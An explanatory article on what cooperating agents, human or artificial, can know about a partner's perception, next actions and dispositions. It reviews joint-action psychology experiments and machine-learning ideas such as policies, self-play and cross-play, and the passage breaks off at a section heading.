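# What cooperative AI agents need to know about their partners' attention, next actions and dispositions

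## What can an agent know about its partner?

How well two agents work together, whether they are people, robots or computer programs, depends partly on what each knows about the other. Suppose two cooks, Ana and Ben, are making dinner in one kitchen. Ana may know what Ben perceives, such as whether he can see the pan of oil on the back burner or has his back to it. She may know what he will do next, which is to tip the onion he is chopping into that pan. She may also know what he would do if the oil caught fire, or if she took over the onions and left him the fish. She may have a fairly good idea of this even if she has cooked beside him for months and neither has ever happened.

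An agent can know one of these things about its partner without knowing the others. Ana can follow Ben's gaze to the pan but not know what he intends to do about it. She can tell from the way he tilts the board that he is about to add the onion, but not know how he behaves in an emergency. Or she may remember that he once threw water on burning oil, but not notice that he has just turned away from the stove.

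The same distinction arises in building artificial agents. A household robot may have access to its partner's camera view, predict the partner's next move, or represent how the partner would respond to circumstances that have not come up. Psychologists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have each studied part of the question of which of these an agent needs in order to cooperate. Another question is whether current evaluations of cooperative AI test for knowledge of what a partner *would* do.

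### Joint action

The psychologists' version of the distinction comes from *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006), a review of experiments on how people act together. Its working definition of joint action is any social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in the environment. *Joint Action* (Vesper, Abramova and colleagues, 2017) quotes this as an often-used definition.

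The definition requires coordinated behaviour and an effect, but no particular mental states. Sebanz and colleagues point out that children start building castles and playing ball with others at around twelve to eighteen months, when their theory of mind (the ability to represent other people's mental states, such as beliefs and intentions) is far from complete. They see this as evidence against philosophers who hold that joint action depends on shared "we" intentions. A robot can therefore take part in a joint action under this definition even if we don't know whether it has intentions.

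Sebanz and colleagues sort what a person can know about a partner into three kinds. One is *joint attention*, which is knowing what others perceive and what they don't. It helps people start acting together, as when one follows another's gaze to the thing they are about to handle, and carry on, as when two people carrying a table both attend to an obstacle. In the strict sense, joint attention is mutual, so each person attends to the obstacle and is aware that the other does too. Shared perception is weaker and requires only that one agent has access to what its partner perceives. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. In one experimental condition, whenever two agents are in the same room, the software adds what each currently perceives to the other's record of the house. It does this whether or not either agent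 registers that the other has seen the same object.

*Action observation* is knowing what others will do. Watching an action activates the corresponding representation in the observer's own motor system, and Sebanz and colleagues report evidence that this helps people anticipate actions as well as understand them. They stress that understanding the current action is often not enough, because a partner has to act in time for the next one. *Prediction in Joint Action* (Sebanz and Knoblich, 2009) divides the prediction into what the other will do, when, and where. Two people changing the sheets need to know whether to begin with the pillow or the blanket, and they must lift the blanket at the same moment and from opposite ends.

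An agent can seem to predict its partner's next action when it has only recognised the current one. If Ana says "he's going to chop the onion" when he is already chopping it, she hasn't predicted anything. Szlatincsán and colleagues scored their agents' predictions both leniently and strictly to distinguish naming the partner's current action from naming the next one.

*Task sharing*, the last heading, is knowing what others should do. Sebanz and colleagues describe it as knowing "the stimulus conditions under which an individual will perform a certain action". Their example is a pedestrian who sees a red traffic light and predicts that cars will probably stop, without needing to watch any particular car. She can also plan further ahead than observation allows, by preparing for something that will happen only when the light changes.

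### The same distinction in terms of policies

In machine learning, an agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. We can write Ben's policy as π(a | s), the probability that he does a in situation s. The situation should include everything he has observed and done so far, not only the current state of the kitchen. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a policy as a map from an agent's own history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over its next action.

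Knowing what Ben perceives tells Ana something about the input to his policy. The policy responds to what he has observed, so if she can see smoke and he cannot, she will go wrong by asking what he does "when there is smoke". To predict his next action, she needs the policy's value at the present s, π(· | s), where s includes the chopping now under way, while knowing his dispositions requires the policy's values at other inputs.

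A disposition is how a partner would act in a given situation, whether or not that situation arises. A counterfactual situation is one that did not arise in the interaction but could have, for instance if the agent had acted differently. The fire and the swap of onions for fish are both counterfactual on a quiet evening, though Ana could have caused the swap just by asking.

Suppose that a third cook, Carl, sometimes takes Ben's place, and that the two men's policies include these values (the numbers are invented):

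| Situation | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Onion ready, oil hot | adds the onion: 0.95 | adds the onion: 0.95 |
| A new order comes in | reads it aloud: 0.90 | reads it aloud: 0.90 |
| The oil catches fire | covers the pan: 0.90 | throws water on it: 0.80 |
| Ana proposes a swap | agrees: 0.95 | refuses: 0.70 |

On an evening with no fire and no talk of swapping, an observer who has the top two rows exactly right can predict both men's actions as well as anyone could. Nothing she has seen distinguishes Ben from Carl. She might know the lower rows in some other way, because she has asked the men, knows where they trained, or has a general theory of cooks, but predicting their next actions perfectly is not evidence that she does.

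The notation also shows that, while the light is green, the pedestrian's knowledge of what drivers do at red concerns a situation that has not arisen. When the light turns red, the same knowledge lets her predict their next action. Sebanz and colleagues rightly present task sharing as an efficient way to predict actions. Their headings group knowledge by how people acquire it (attending together, watching, knowing the task), while the formal distinction groups it by which part of the policy it covers.

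An agent has more to keep track of when its partner learns. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of how artificial agents predict one another, distinguishes agents that respond only to their latest observation from agents that adapt to what they have seen before. If Ben threw water last week and someone then showed him the fire blanket, his response this week will differ. He still has a policy, because s includes the history, but Ana must specify which history she is assuming when she asks what he would do.

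### Where tasks and dispositions part

Task sharing is an older idea that partly overlaps with knowledge of dispositions, since a task pairs conditions with actions. But a task rule gives only the action that somebody ought to perform in each condition it covers, while a policy also gives the probability of everything that this particular person might do instead.

Errors most clearly show the limits of knowing a partner's task. Sebanz and Knoblich note that someone who knows her partner's task can compare what he is doing with what he should be doing, and so adjust to his mistakes or even prevent them. But she can't learn from the task rule how often he departs from it or under what conditions. Similarly, an artificial agent's model of another agent is simpler to learn if it assumes that the other always does the same thing after a given history, as Albrecht and Stone observe, but this assumption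 rules out both mistakes and deliberate randomness.

The rule doesn't cover refusals either. Ben's job may be to plate whatever comes off the stove, but he may still refuse to send a dish containing nuts to a guest with a nut allergy. Nor does any task description cover every situation. Nobody told Ben what to do if Ana fainted, but he would still respond in some way.

A partner's limits of ability also matter. The 2006 review treats these separately, under action coordination, where Sebanz and colleagues describe pairs of people lifting planks and taking each other's reach into account. *A minimal architecture for joint action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes more sharply between the partner's task, "task x", and the partner, "X". A person may represent task x in an agent-neutral way, without representing who performs it, or may tie it to features of the partner such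 as the length of his arms. For example, Ana may know that whoever stands at the sink drains the pasta when the timer rings. This lets her predict what other cooks will do, but not what Ben will do if he has a bad wrist and can't lift the full pot.

Vesper and colleagues also think that basic joint action requires neither representation. In their example, someone lifting one handle of a two-handled picnic basket represents the goal of getting it into the car and her own part in it, and realises that her part is not enough. They write this as "ME + X", where X could be another agent or just some other force. If they are right, people can act together while knowing very little about each other, and any claim that they need to know more has to be justified case by case.

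### Dispositions, abilities, goals and beliefs

Philosophers have argued for decades over what a disposition is. The simplest account, called the simple conditional analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), holds that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. The definition given above for partners has the same form. So two things can have behaved identically and still have different dispositions, as Ben and Carl do.

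The account has well-known counterexamples. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if someone struck it, yet many philosophers want to say that it is still disposed to break and that the packing merely masks the disposition. Similarly, if a head chef stood next to Carl and would catch his arm before the water left the jug, we could ask whether Carl is still disposed to throw water on burning oil. One reply in the literature is to specify the condition more fully, so that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck *without* the packing. That reply suits the study of cooperation quite well. Ana needs to know whether water will hit the oil, so for her purposes the chef belongs in the description of the situation. The remaining philosophical dispute, chiefly over whether dispositions must be intrinsic to the things that have them, makes no difference to her.

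A partner's dispositions need to be distinguished from its abilities, goals and beliefs, although philosophers have used "ability" and "capacity" as near-synonyms of "disposition". An ability, in the narrower sense used here, is what a partner can do if it tries. Ben may know how to use a fire blanket and still freeze. A goal is an outcome that the partner favours, and it does not determine which action the partner will take. Ben and Carl both want to save the kitchen, but one reaches for a lid and the other reaches for the tap, perhaps because they have different beliefs about what water does to burning oil.

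Beliefs are the hardest to separate from dispositions, because on one view they are dispositions. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives the example that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. Even so, a single belief doesn't determine what the partner will do, which also depends on what the partner wants and is able to do.

Together, though, goals, beliefs and abilities are good evidence of dispositions, and often the only evidence of what a partner would do in situations nobody has seen. Albrecht and Stone describe methods in which the modelling agent assumes that its partner maximises an unknown utility function (a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome), estimates that function from the partner's past actions, and predicts that the partner will take the action that scores highest on it. These predictions can cover situations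 not yet observed, but they assume that the partner chooses rationally, and a man who panics near fire fits that assumption poorly. Theory of mind supports similar inferences, from what someone believes and wants to what he would do, but an agent may represent a partner's belief correctly and never draw the inference.

### Artificial partners

Artificial agents get their policies in different ways. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. In the cooperative version, all agents receive the same reward, and training aims to raise the expected total over the whole interaction, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses actions in an environment over many steps. In the household simulation of Szlatincsán and colleagues, each agent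 adds every new observation to a running text that also holds its instructions, earlier reasoning and earlier actions. The model then generates further reasoning and the next action from that text. Such an agent also has a policy, because the model gives a probability for each action after each history, although the policy is not written out as a table.

A partner model is whatever an agent represents about its partner and uses to predict the partner or choose its own action. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent broadly, as a function that takes part of the observed history and predicts a property of interest, such as a future action, a type of behaviour or a goal. Szlatincsán and colleagues use a narrower notion of partner modelling, which ranges from reacting to the partner's observed state to anticipating its next action. That range excludes what the partner would do in other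 situations, although an agent that knew this could often predict the partner's next action too.

The experiments often pair artificial agents in one of two ways. In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself, though Wolski and colleagues use the term more loosely to include play with the partners it trained alongside. In cross-play, agents that trained separately, or that different people built, play together. The term "cross-play" comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), who paired separately trained models of the same category in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* as an easy proxy for testing them with people.

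For a two-player game, let J(A, B) be the expected total reward when A takes the first seat and B the second. If A₁ trained with B₁, and A₂ trained separately with B₂, the self-play scores are J(A₁, B₁) and J(A₂, B₂). The cross-play score is the average of the two mixed pairings, ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(A₂, B₁)]. If both original pairs score 10 and the mixed pairs score 4 and 6, the cross-play score is 5, which is 5 points lower than the self-play score.

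*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) explains that such gaps arise because self-play often leads agents into arbitrary conventions that work only among those that trained together. Two cooks who have only ever worked with each other might use a tap on the counter to mean "hot pan behind you", and a newcomer would take it for impatience. Prediction is even easier for an agent paired with an exact copy of itself. Because the two share a policy, the agent can assume its partner will do what it would do and be right even in situations neither has met, whereas the same assumption about a stranger is a guess.

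## How do shared attention and action prediction help people act together?

People never have an exact copy of themselves as a partner, so they coordinate partly by watching each other and partly by predicting what the other will do next. Psychologists have tried to measure how much each helps.

### Seeing a partner's work

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, asked pairs of students who did not know each other to build ten Lego models. One student, the director, had a finished model that the builder couldn't see, and had to tell the builder how to copy it from loose blocks. Each model had six to eight blocks and didn't resemble a familiar object, so the director couldn't just say "make a bridge". For 14 of the pairs, a low barrier across the table hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director. Another 14 pairs worked without it. For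 half of the models, a higher barrier also kept the partners from seeing each other's faces.

Pairs needed 90 seconds per model when the director could see the builder's workspace and 194 seconds when she could not. They also used fewer than half as many words when the workspace was visible (213 against 450). Accuracy was about the same. Of the 280 models, five from pairs with a visible workspace and seven from pairs with a hidden one contained a mistake. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

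The pairs with the barrier stayed accurate by talking more. One builder, told to put a blue block on the yellow ones farthest from him, asked whether these were the ones closest to the green block. Once told they were, he mentioned that the green block was still loose and waited for another "yeah". Without the barrier, a builder silently put the same block in place, and the director glanced at it and went on. For one model, Clark and Krych measured how long pairs took to get each block into its correct position and how long they then spent checking it. Checking took up 21% of the total time when the workspace was hidden and 5% when it was visible.

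Letting the director see the builder as well as hear him mostly saved time, and accuracy fell sharply only when the director got no feedback at all. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders worked from the recordings a week later, pausing and rewinding as often as they liked. These builders got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for pairs who talked across the barrier. When Clark and Krych gave the worst set of recordings to a second builder, he made about as many mistakes as the first, which suggests that the instructions were at fault. A director who could hear her builder would have learned from his questions which instructions were unclear.

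In some tasks a person needs to know where her partner is looking and can't work it out from his hands. In *Coordinating cognition*, Brennan, Chen and colleagues (2008) had pairs in separate places search a display of Qs for a single O. Each searcher wore an eyetracker, and in one condition a cursor on each person's screen showed where the other was looking. In another condition they could talk, and in a third they had the cursor and could also talk. According to Vesper and colleagues, pairs did best when they had feedback about each other's search, perhaps because it let them divide up the display, and talking did not improve their performance. In controlled studies of shared gaze more generally, pairs have sometimes taken little more than half as long as a lone searcher, without making more errors.

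Part of that saving comes from having two people. Suppose that everyone inspects one letter at a time, at the same speed, in random order and without repeats. On average, a lone searcher finds the O after inspecting half of the display. If two people ignore each other and either can end the search, they finish when each has inspected about a third, which takes two-thirds of the lone searcher's time. If they split the display perfectly, each inspects only a quarter, which halves the time. When there is no O, two people who ignore each other save no time, because each must check every letter, but a perfect split still halves the time. Knowing where a partner is looking matters most when one person's work makes the other's unnecessary. Wahn and Schmitz (2022), in *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, suggest that dividing a search this way could be useful in airport security screening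 and lifeguarding.

### What mutual awareness adds

The builders also knew that the directors were watching, and they used this knowledge to communicate. Shared perception is enough for a director to see that a block is in the wrong place, but a builder who knows she is looking can also use a block to ask her a question. Clark and Krych went through videotapes of 16 models being built frame by frame and found 332 moments at which a builder held his hands still. In two-thirds of these, he was making a gesture whose only use was to communicate. Most often he poised a block just above the spot where he thought it belonged, or held one up for the director to inspect. Directors responded to nearly all of these gestures as if the builder had asked a question, and they often changed an instruction in mid-sentence.

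Clark and Krych call such an act a *signal*, because both people understand that one of them means something by it. They contrast it with a *symptom*, which reveals something without being meant to. If Ben hesitates over the salt with his back to Ana, his hesitation is a symptom. If he holds the salt over the pot and looks at her, he is asking whether to add it, which would be pointless unless he knew she could see him. The builders' speech also changed when the workspace was visible, with 31% of turns containing a pointing word or phrase such as "this", "there" or "like that", compared with 11% when it was hidden.

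Removing the barrier let the director see the builder's work and also let the builder know that she could see it, so the experiment does not measure how much of the saved time is due to mutual awareness. Having the director watch through a hidden camera would separate the two effects. She could still check each block without asking, which would probably save some time, but the builder would have no reason to poise a block and wait.

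Studies of video links also suggest that seeing the work is not always enough. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004) describes research on realistic tasks in which pairs working side by side consistently did better than pairs using various communication tools. Results were mixed when video supplied the shared view, as in some studies where an expert guided someone repairing a bicycle. One possible reason is that people sitting side by side can tell what their partner sees, while someone on camera may have to guess what the camera shows.

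Children's development fits the idea that joint attention supports joint action. Infants begin to follow other people's gaze and show them things around their first birthday. They get better at this over the following months, which is also when, according to Sebanz and colleagues, they start to build and play ball with others. This is fairly weak evidence, since children of that age are also learning to walk and talk, and either might help them play. Their partners are also often adults, who can do most of the coordinating. Vesper and colleagues give the example of an infant who wants a toy from a high shelf. The adult lifts her and she grabs it, without needing to represent what the adult is doing.

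### Simulating a partner's movements

Reaction time seriously limits what people can do by watching each other. A pianist who waited to hear her partner's note before playing her own would always be late. The usual explanation is that people avoid this delay through *motor simulation*, using their own action systems to predict someone else's movement.

In this theory, when Ana reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to her arm and also predicts what the command will do. The prediction is x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where xₜ is the present state of her arm, uₜ is the command, f is an internal model of how her body responds, and x̂ₜ₊₁ is the predicted state a moment later. She then compares the prediction with what she sees and feels, and improves the model if they differ. When Ben reaches for the cup, Ana can see his arm but not the command his brain sends to it. The theory proposes that seeing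 his movement activates the command she would use to make it herself. Her internal model can then use that command to predict where Ben's hand will be and when, while her own arm stays still.

If people predict movements by simulating them, they should be better at predicting movements they can make themselves. The evidence mostly supports this. In a study cited by Vesper and colleagues, infants who could crawl showed more signs of motor simulation when watching other infants crawl than when watching them walk. The 2017 review *Joint Action* reports that expert footballers predict the direction of a kick from the kicker's body better than novices do. But experts have also seen many more kicks, so they might have learned what to look for without simulating anything.

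People should also be best at predicting their own actions. Keller, Knoblich and Repp (2007) tested this by having professional pianists play one part of a duet along with a recording of the other. Vesper and colleagues report that the pianists synchronised better with recordings of their own earlier playing than with recordings of another pianist. Playing along with one's own recording is the nearest human equivalent to self-play, and it has a similar advantage. But a recording cannot adjust to the person playing with it. Loehr and Palmer (2011), in *Temporal coordination between performing musicians*, pointed out that most evidence for simulation came from people observing or accompanying recorded actions, and set out to test simulation between live partners who could adapt to each other.

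Eye movements show prediction more directly. Flanagan and Johansson (2003) recorded where people looked while they stacked blocks and while they watched someone else do it. Flanagan Lab's *Gaze behaviour during action observation* explains that in both cases, people looked at the place where the hand would pick up or put down a block before the hand got there. When an unseen actor moved the blocks, so that they seemed to move on their own, observers' eyes often followed the blocks instead. The difference suggests that seeing a hand matters, but it doesn't establish that observers simulated the hand's movement. They may have relied on visual clues that a moving block doesn't give, such as the hand's shape as it opens to grasp.

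Infants seem to find it harder to look ahead in this way when two people share the work. In *Perception of Individual and Joint Action in Infants and Adults*, Keitel, Prinz and Daum (2014) had adults and infants of nine and twelve months watch one person or two people stack blocks. The adults anticipated the goals equally fast in both cases, but the infants were slower when two people stacked the blocks. This would make sense if anticipation depends on experience of acting, since infants of that age have done little building with anyone else.

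Simulation alone can't explain how people predict actions, because the same movement may lead to different actions. In *Predicting others' actions from their social contexts*, Azaad and Sebanz (2023) showed people videos of an actor walking towards a piece of furniture, sometimes with a second person standing beside it. Viewers had stronger expectations about what the actor would do when the second person was there. A matching object in the same place did not have this effect. Walking towards a table looks much the same whether or not someone is waiting to help lift it, so the viewers must have used their knowledge of the situation as well as the movement they saw.

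### Learning to brake with a partner

*Constraints of Embodiment on Action Coordination* (Knoblich and Jordan, 2000) used a simple computer game to test whether people can also plan around each other's actions. A target moved across the screen at constant speed and reversed abruptly at the edges. Players had to keep a second object, the tracker, on top of it. Each press of the right-hand key added a fixed amount to the tracker's velocity towards the right, and each press of the left-hand key added the same amount towards the left. Fifteen people played alone with both keys, and another thirty played in pairs with one key each. A partition separated the partners, who could not talk. Each partner saw the same display on their own screen and heard a high tone for every right press and a low tone for every left press.

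In the middle of the screen the task is easy, because whoever sees the tracker falling behind can speed it up. Near the edges, speeding up to catch the target makes the tracker overshoot when the target turns round. If five right presses have brought the tracker up to speed, it takes five left presses to stop it and more to send it back. The players can avoid overshooting only by braking before the target turns, which makes the tracker fall behind for a while. A person with both keys can decide to accept this. In a pair, one player may brake early while the other sees the gap widening and presses to close it. The players also swap roles at the other edge, since the right-hand key accelerates a tracker moving right and brakes one moving left.

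Pairs were much worse than individuals in the first block of 40 trials, but after the second block they had caught up. They still braked early less often than individuals, but when they did, they began farther from the edge. Knoblich and Jordan interpret this as allowing for the partner's presses in the opposite direction. Pairs' turning points at the two edges differed widely at first, because a different person was responsible for braking at each side, but pairs came to turn the tracker at about the same distance from both edges, as individuals had done from the start.

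All the players in this experiment heard the tones. *Action Coordination in Groups and Individuals* (Knoblich and Jordan, 2003) concludes from a later experiment that groups need information about each other's actions to learn to plan ahead effectively. In this task, the tones supplied that information by marking the timing of each key press. The tones matter even though both players can see the tracker, because its movement shows only the net effect of their presses. If R and L are the numbers of right and left presses over a short interval and *a* is the effect of one press, the tracker's velocity changes by *a*(R − L), so two opposite presses look the same as none. A player who kept count of her own presses could in principle work out her partner's from the change in speed, but hardly anyone could do that while playing. With the tones, she hears at once that her partner has started to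 brake.

It is less clear what the successful pairs had learned. They may have learned to predict each other's presses. Vesper and colleagues suggest instead that partners in the 2003 experiment learned how their combined actions would move the tracker. Or each player may have adjusted where they started braking until the result looked right, without representing the other player at all. Because the target kept repeating the same movement, all three would have led to similar scores.

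### Which abilities matter?

Sacheli, Arcangeli and colleagues (2021), in *Taking apart what brings us together*, studied individual differences among 58 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. If joint action depends on predicting movements, people who are good at this should behave differently in a joint task from people who are not. The same reasoning applies to taking another's visual perspective and to theory of mind.

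Each participant sat opposite an experimenter's assistant, who played the part of a partner. Both had a large button, which they pressed with the whole hand, and a small one, which they pressed with a finger. For the participant, the large button made a lion appear on a screen and the small one a frog. The assistant always went first. In the interactive task, the participant had to produce the same animal as the assistant or a different one. In the non-interactive task, she heard which animal to produce, so the assistant's choice made no difference, although she still had to wait for her turn. In half of the trials, the assistant's buttons worked the other way round, so that her large button produced the frog. The participants knew this, and a yellow sheet in front of the buttons reminded them. Their average response times were:

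| Task | Partner's buttons work the same way | Partner's buttons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 780 ms | 898 ms |
| Non-interactive | 778 ms | 802 ms |

Reversing the partner's buttons thus slowed the participant by about 118 milliseconds when she had to respond to the partner's choice and by 23 milliseconds when she did not. The interaction between the two factors was significant and fairly large (partial η² = 0.21).

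Afterwards, the participants took three tests. To measure action prediction, Sacheli and colleagues showed participants a picture of the assistant's hand partway to a button and timed how quickly they could say which animal would appear. To measure perspective-taking, they had participants count the dots they could see in a pictured room, and recorded how much participants slowed down when a cartoon figure in that room could see fewer dots. The theory-of-mind test had twenty short stories, and participants had to spot and explain the ten in which someone made a social blunder.

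Only action prediction was related to the additional cost of reversal in the interactive task (standardised β = −0.28, p = 0.036). Perspective-taking was related to the cost of reversal across both tasks (β = 0.31, p = 0.020). Theory-of-mind scores were not related to either, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were more than five times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one.

Surprisingly, people who were better at action prediction slowed down more when their partner's buttons were reversed. Sacheli and colleagues explain that these participants were predicting the partner's animal from her hand, based on what the same movement would produce if they made it themselves. Stronger predictions would therefore mislead them more when the buttons were reversed. On this interpretation, a person can know that her partner's buttons work differently and still make the wrong motor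 prediction. But the better predictors may instead have slowed down because they tried harder to translate each movement into the correct animal.

The study gives weak support to the view that action prediction has a special role in joint action. Neither of the two significant relationships would survive a standard correction for testing three abilities. Sacheli and colleagues had also reasoned that good perspective-taking might reduce the hesitation caused by reversal, but participants who were better at it showed more of this hesitation. Participants made almost no mistakes, so the study measured hesitation rather than whether people cooperated successfully. The partner also followed instructions and did not adapt. Theory of mind may still help in other kinds of joint action, and Sacheli and colleagues expect it to matter more in longer or more complex tasks, or when people communicate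 in words.

### How little is enough?

Vesper and colleagues' minimal architecture describes what one person needs to take part in a joint action. She must represent a goal and her own task but, as the picnic-basket example showed, she may not need to represent her partner's task. She must also *monitor* whether things are going as they should and *predict*, by motor simulation, what is about to happen. She need not monitor or predict everything. Two expert pianists may monitor only the music they produce together, while a teacher playing with a pupil will probably listen to the pupil's part as well.

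The architecture also includes *coordination smoothers*, Vesper and colleagues' term for ways of making coordination easier. Ana can make herself more predictable, for example by varying her movements less, or she can keep to her own side of the worktop so that there is less to coordinate. These should be most useful when a person knows little about her partner's task. In one duet experiment, pianists who could hear less of the performance raised their fingers higher and synchronised their head movements more. So an agent that cannot predict its partner may still cooperate well by making itself easy to predict.

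Cooperation that looks sophisticated might require little understanding of the partner. Two chimpanzees can get food from a shelf by pulling the two ends of a rope at about the same time, and chimpanzees choose good partners for this task. But Vesper and colleagues point out that a chimpanzee might time its pull by waiting for the rope to tighten, which happens when the other starts to pull. It would then be responding to the rope and would not need to represent the other chimpanzee's task.

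The architecture leaves out long-term planning, language, shared intentions and commitments. It covers the next few seconds, so it can help explain how two pianists stay together but not how they agreed to perform. It also doesn't specify whether the predictions are about this particular partner. *A predictive processing framework for joint action and communication* proposes that people acting together use agent-neutral models, which do not assign separate predictions to oneself and one's partner, and that these models make it easy to switch roles. If so, two people could coordinate closely without either knowing much about the other as an individual.

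### Synchrony without prediction

Some researchers think that people can coordinate without any representations or predictions. In their view, perceiving another person's movement can directly affect one's own, and the two people behave like any other pair of coupled systems. A standard example is *Rocking Together* (2007), by Richardson, Marsh and colleagues, in which people in rocking chairs started rocking in sync.

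The simplest mathematical model of such coupling shows how this can happen. Let φ be how far one chair is ahead of the other in its cycle, Δω the difference between the speeds at which they would rock if the people ignored each other, and K the strength of the coupling. Then

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ.

If K is greater than Δω, the chairs settle into a common rhythm with a constant lag, given by sin φ = Δω/K. When K is twice Δω, the naturally faster chair stays 30 degrees ahead. If K is less than Δω, they keep drifting out of step. The coupling may be mechanical, as when two people hold one plank, or it may come only from seeing each other. The equation does not represent what either person expects the other to do.

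The coupling account explains continuous, repetitive movement well, including the way people sway together in conversation. It works less well for the tracking game. Near the edge, a player has to widen the gap between tracker and target briefly to avoid a much larger one, so a player who only responds to the current gap will press the wrong key. Vesper and colleagues accept the coupling account of how movements synchronise, and add that synchrony may also be a coordination smoother. In their example, two people already rocking together can each more easily tell when the other will pass her a mug of hot chocolate. But they think a strict version of the account has trouble explaining separate, complementary actions such as passing the mug. Researchers who favour coupling have since extended it to goal-directed tasks in which partners take complementary roles, so the boundary between the two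 explanations is not settled.

Motor simulation explains coordination better when timing is tight and the partner's movement is visible or audible, as in a duet. Neither motor simulation nor coupling explains much about the Lego pairs. The director had to anticipate that her builder might misunderstand "the yellow ones farthest from you", and she could not do that by simulating his hand movements.

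## Do people represent what a partner would do in other situations?

The director had to anticipate a partner's responses. Most experiments on how people do this use much simpler tasks than building with Lego. They test whether a person who has heard her partner's instructions represents the rule for what he does in each situation, even when she doesn't need it. Psychologists call representing a partner's rule *task co-representation*, and usually test for it with the joint Simon task.

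### The joint Simon task

The joint task grew out of an older task for one person. In one version, the person sees pictures of a hand with a red or green ring on its index finger, which points left or right. She presses the left button for red and the right button for green. She responds more slowly when the finger points away from the correct button, even though its direction is irrelevant. This is called the Simon effect. *Twin Peaks* (Sebanz, Knoblich and colleagues, 2006) gives the usual explanation that a finger pointing right automatically activates the right-hand response, which competes with the left-hand one. If she has only one button, and presses it for red but not for green, no other response competes with hers and the effect usually disappears.

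Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz (2003), in *Your Task is my Task*, divided the two responses between two people. Suppose Ana sits on the left and responds to red, while Ben sits 40 centimetres to her right and responds to green. On each trial a cross appears briefly, followed by one of four pictures for half a second. Ana or Ben must respond within a second of the picture appearing.

| Picture | Ana | Ben |
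|---|---|---|
| Red ring, finger points at Ana | presses (compatible) | waits |
| Red ring, finger points at Ben | presses (incompatible) | waits |
| Green ring, finger points at Ben | waits | presses (compatible) |
| Green ring, finger points at Ana | waits | presses (incompatible) |

Ana only has to press for red, so she would do best to ignore what Ben does for green. If she succeeds, the finger should affect her no more than when she does the same task beside an empty chair.

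Sebanz and colleagues had 32 people do the task both alone and in pairs. People were about as fast in pairs as alone, but the difference between compatible and incompatible trials was larger in pairs (F(1, 31) = 7.46, p < 0.05). Average response times in the colour tasks all fell between about 295 and 345 milliseconds, so the differences were at most a few hundredths of a second. In *Representing others' actions* (2003), the journal article that introduced the joint task, the effect appeared only in pairs, and it was similar to the effect for one person with both buttons. It concluded that people represent a partner's action as functionally equivalent to their own. On this view, a finger pointing at Ben activates the idea of *his* button press, and Ana has to overcome this before she can press her own.

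Even so, Ana may represent only that somebody next to her takes turns with her, without representing his rule. Sebanz and colleagues tested this by having the partner respond to the direction of the finger, while the other person still responded to the colour of the ring. Eight partners pressed when the finger pointed at themselves, and another eight pressed when it pointed at the person responding to colour. If people represented their partner only as another agent, the new rule should have made no difference. The finger's effect on the colour-responders grew considerably when their partners pressed for a finger pointing at themselves, but not when they pressed for one pointing at the colour-responders.

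The partners' own response times are harder to explain spatially. They responded to the finger and could ignore the ring, whose colour doesn't indicate a direction. Yet they were slower when the colour also required the other person to press. We would expect this if they had represented the other person's rule, but practice could also explain it. These people also did the colour task in a different part of the experiment. If each person kept the same colour throughout, they had practised *not* pressing for the other person's colour, and that habit might have slowed them down. With only eight pairs for each version of the partner's rule, the experiment provides only weak evidence on its own.

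### Holding back on a partner's turn

If a green ring makes Ana think of pressing a button, she must stop herself from pressing hers. In *Twin Peaks*, Sebanz and colleagues looked for signs of this inhibition by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people as they did the task alone and in pairs. They measured the P3, a positive change in voltage a few hundred milliseconds after a stimulus. On trials where a person must not respond, researchers take a larger P3 as a sign that she is inhibiting a response more strongly.

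The voltage at the front midline electrode on these trials averaged 5.3 to 5.7 microvolts in pairs, depending on where the finger pointed, and 0.8 to 1.7 microvolts when people were alone. The difference was smaller towards the back of the head but significant over all the electrodes in the analysis (p < 0.05). A person responding only to red did nothing on green trials in both conditions, but in pairs, green meant that somebody else should act.

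In pairs, though, the partner did act. If people responded about as quickly as in the 2003 experiment, the partner had usually pressed the button before Sebanz and colleagues measured this voltage, 450 to 550 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Some of the difference might therefore come from seeing or hearing the press. In their review of joint action, Sebanz and colleagues report that the slower responses occur even when people can't observe their partner's actions. This makes the press a less likely explanation for the slower responses, but it doesn't show what caused the change in voltage.

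Ramnani and Miall (2004) put the partner in another room. According to the review by Sebanz and colleagues, participants learned which response went with which stimulus, then saw signals showing whether they, the person in the other room or a computer should respond. When it was the other person's turn, participants anticipated the response although they could not observe it. This was associated with activity in motor areas of the brain and in areas usually involved in thinking about other people's mental states. The partner was not beside them to distract them or make a noise, so this is better evidence that knowing the rule someone follows is enough to make people anticipate what that person will do.

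Ramnani and Miall's results also cast some doubt on the idea that people represent a partner's action just as they represent their own. *Twin Peaks* describes the dorsal premotor cortex as active when people respond according to a rule they have learned. In monkeys, it also seems to be active when a stimulus calls for another individual to respond. But when Ramnani and Miall's participants anticipated another person's response, the activity was instead in the ventral premotor cortex and in areas associated with thinking about minds. People may know both their own rule and their partner's but use them differently.

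### The waving cat

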